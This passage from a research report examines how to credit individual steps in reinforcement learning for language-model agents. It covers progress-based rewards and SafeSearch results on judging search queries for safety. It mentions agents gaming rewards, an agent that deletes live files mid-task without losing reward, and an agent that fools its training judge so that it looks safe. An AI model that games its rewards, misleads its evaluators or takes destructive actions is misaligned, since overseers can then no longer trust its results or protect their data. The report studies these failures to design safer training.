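The most useful comparison holds the score of each run constant. In one condition, the researchers added the final progress to the run's score and credited every turn equally. In another, they also credited progress to the turn that made it, and in a third they spread that turn's reward gradually over its tokens. The table shows the share of tasks completed in the main test, averaged over three training runs:

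| Reward | 4B model | 9B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Progress added to the run's score | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Progress also credited to the turn | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Turn's credit spread over its tokens | 63.2% | 74.6% | 78.5% |

Telling the model when it had made progress added another 2 to 6 points, while telling it how much progress it had made helped little or not at all. The fixed checks also make gaming harder, because the agent has to change the applications to get any reward. The advantage was smaller with larger models, and with the 35-billion-parameter model, the best method that used only results did almost as well (78.5 percent).

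These rewards would not protect the live files. Ma and colleagues counted only checks that fail at the start of a task. A check that the files still exist passes at the start, so it would not count towards progress, and the turn that deleted them would lose no reward. A final check could still fail the run, but that would penalize every turn.

Other experiments favour step-level credit too. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) adds the run's outcome to the average of several verdicts on each step. It cites earlier work in which such a combination beat outcome rewards alone for agents that use graphical interfaces, play text games or write code. *AttnSR* (2026) traces the model's attention backward from its final response, without a separate judge, and assigns more of the reward to the steps that the response drew on. This improved results on simulated science tasks and cut the number of interactions by 30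 percent. However, an agent's final message may not draw on a destructive step, so this method would probably give step 137 little blame.

### Penalizing a harmful search

Most of these experiments measure whether the agent completes its task, and few measure harm. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of how errors in judging agent runs affect the agents.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, did measure harm. They trained search agents on a mixture of ordinary questions and harmful requests, such as how to track somebody without consent. A language model judged the final answers to the harmful requests for safety and helpfulness. In some conditions, it also judged each search query, and the agent gained a small reward for a safe query and lost more for an unsafe one. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter agent gave harmful answers on three sets of harmful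 requests:

| Reward in training | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to ordinary questions only | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Plus safety and helpfulness of final answers | 8.9% | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Plus both of these and safety of each query | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Plus safety of final answers | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Plus safety of final answers and of each query | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

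Judging the final answers produced most of the reduction in harmful answers. When the agent also earned points for helpfulness, scoring each query reduced harmful answers further on all three sets. Without the helpfulness reward, scoring each query made the agent slightly more harmful on two of the three sets.

The likely reason is how often the agents searched. An agent rewarded only for safe final answers learned to refuse, and it searched in 1–15 percent of cases. Rewarding safe queries gave it a reason to search again, which brought back some risk. With the helpfulness reward, scoring the queries instead reduced searching from 28–42 percent of cases to 5–22 percent. Some of the added safety therefore came from searching less rather than searching more carefully.

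The same judge model scored the agents during training and measured their harmfulness afterwards, so an agent that had learned to fool it would have looked safe. The runs also involved harmful requests and at most three searches, whereas in the running example the request is innocent and one step in 200 does the damage. To test that case, researchers could train two agents with the same total penalty for destructive commands, applying it to the score of the whole run for one agent and at the command itself for the other, and then count the destructive commands each agent still issues.
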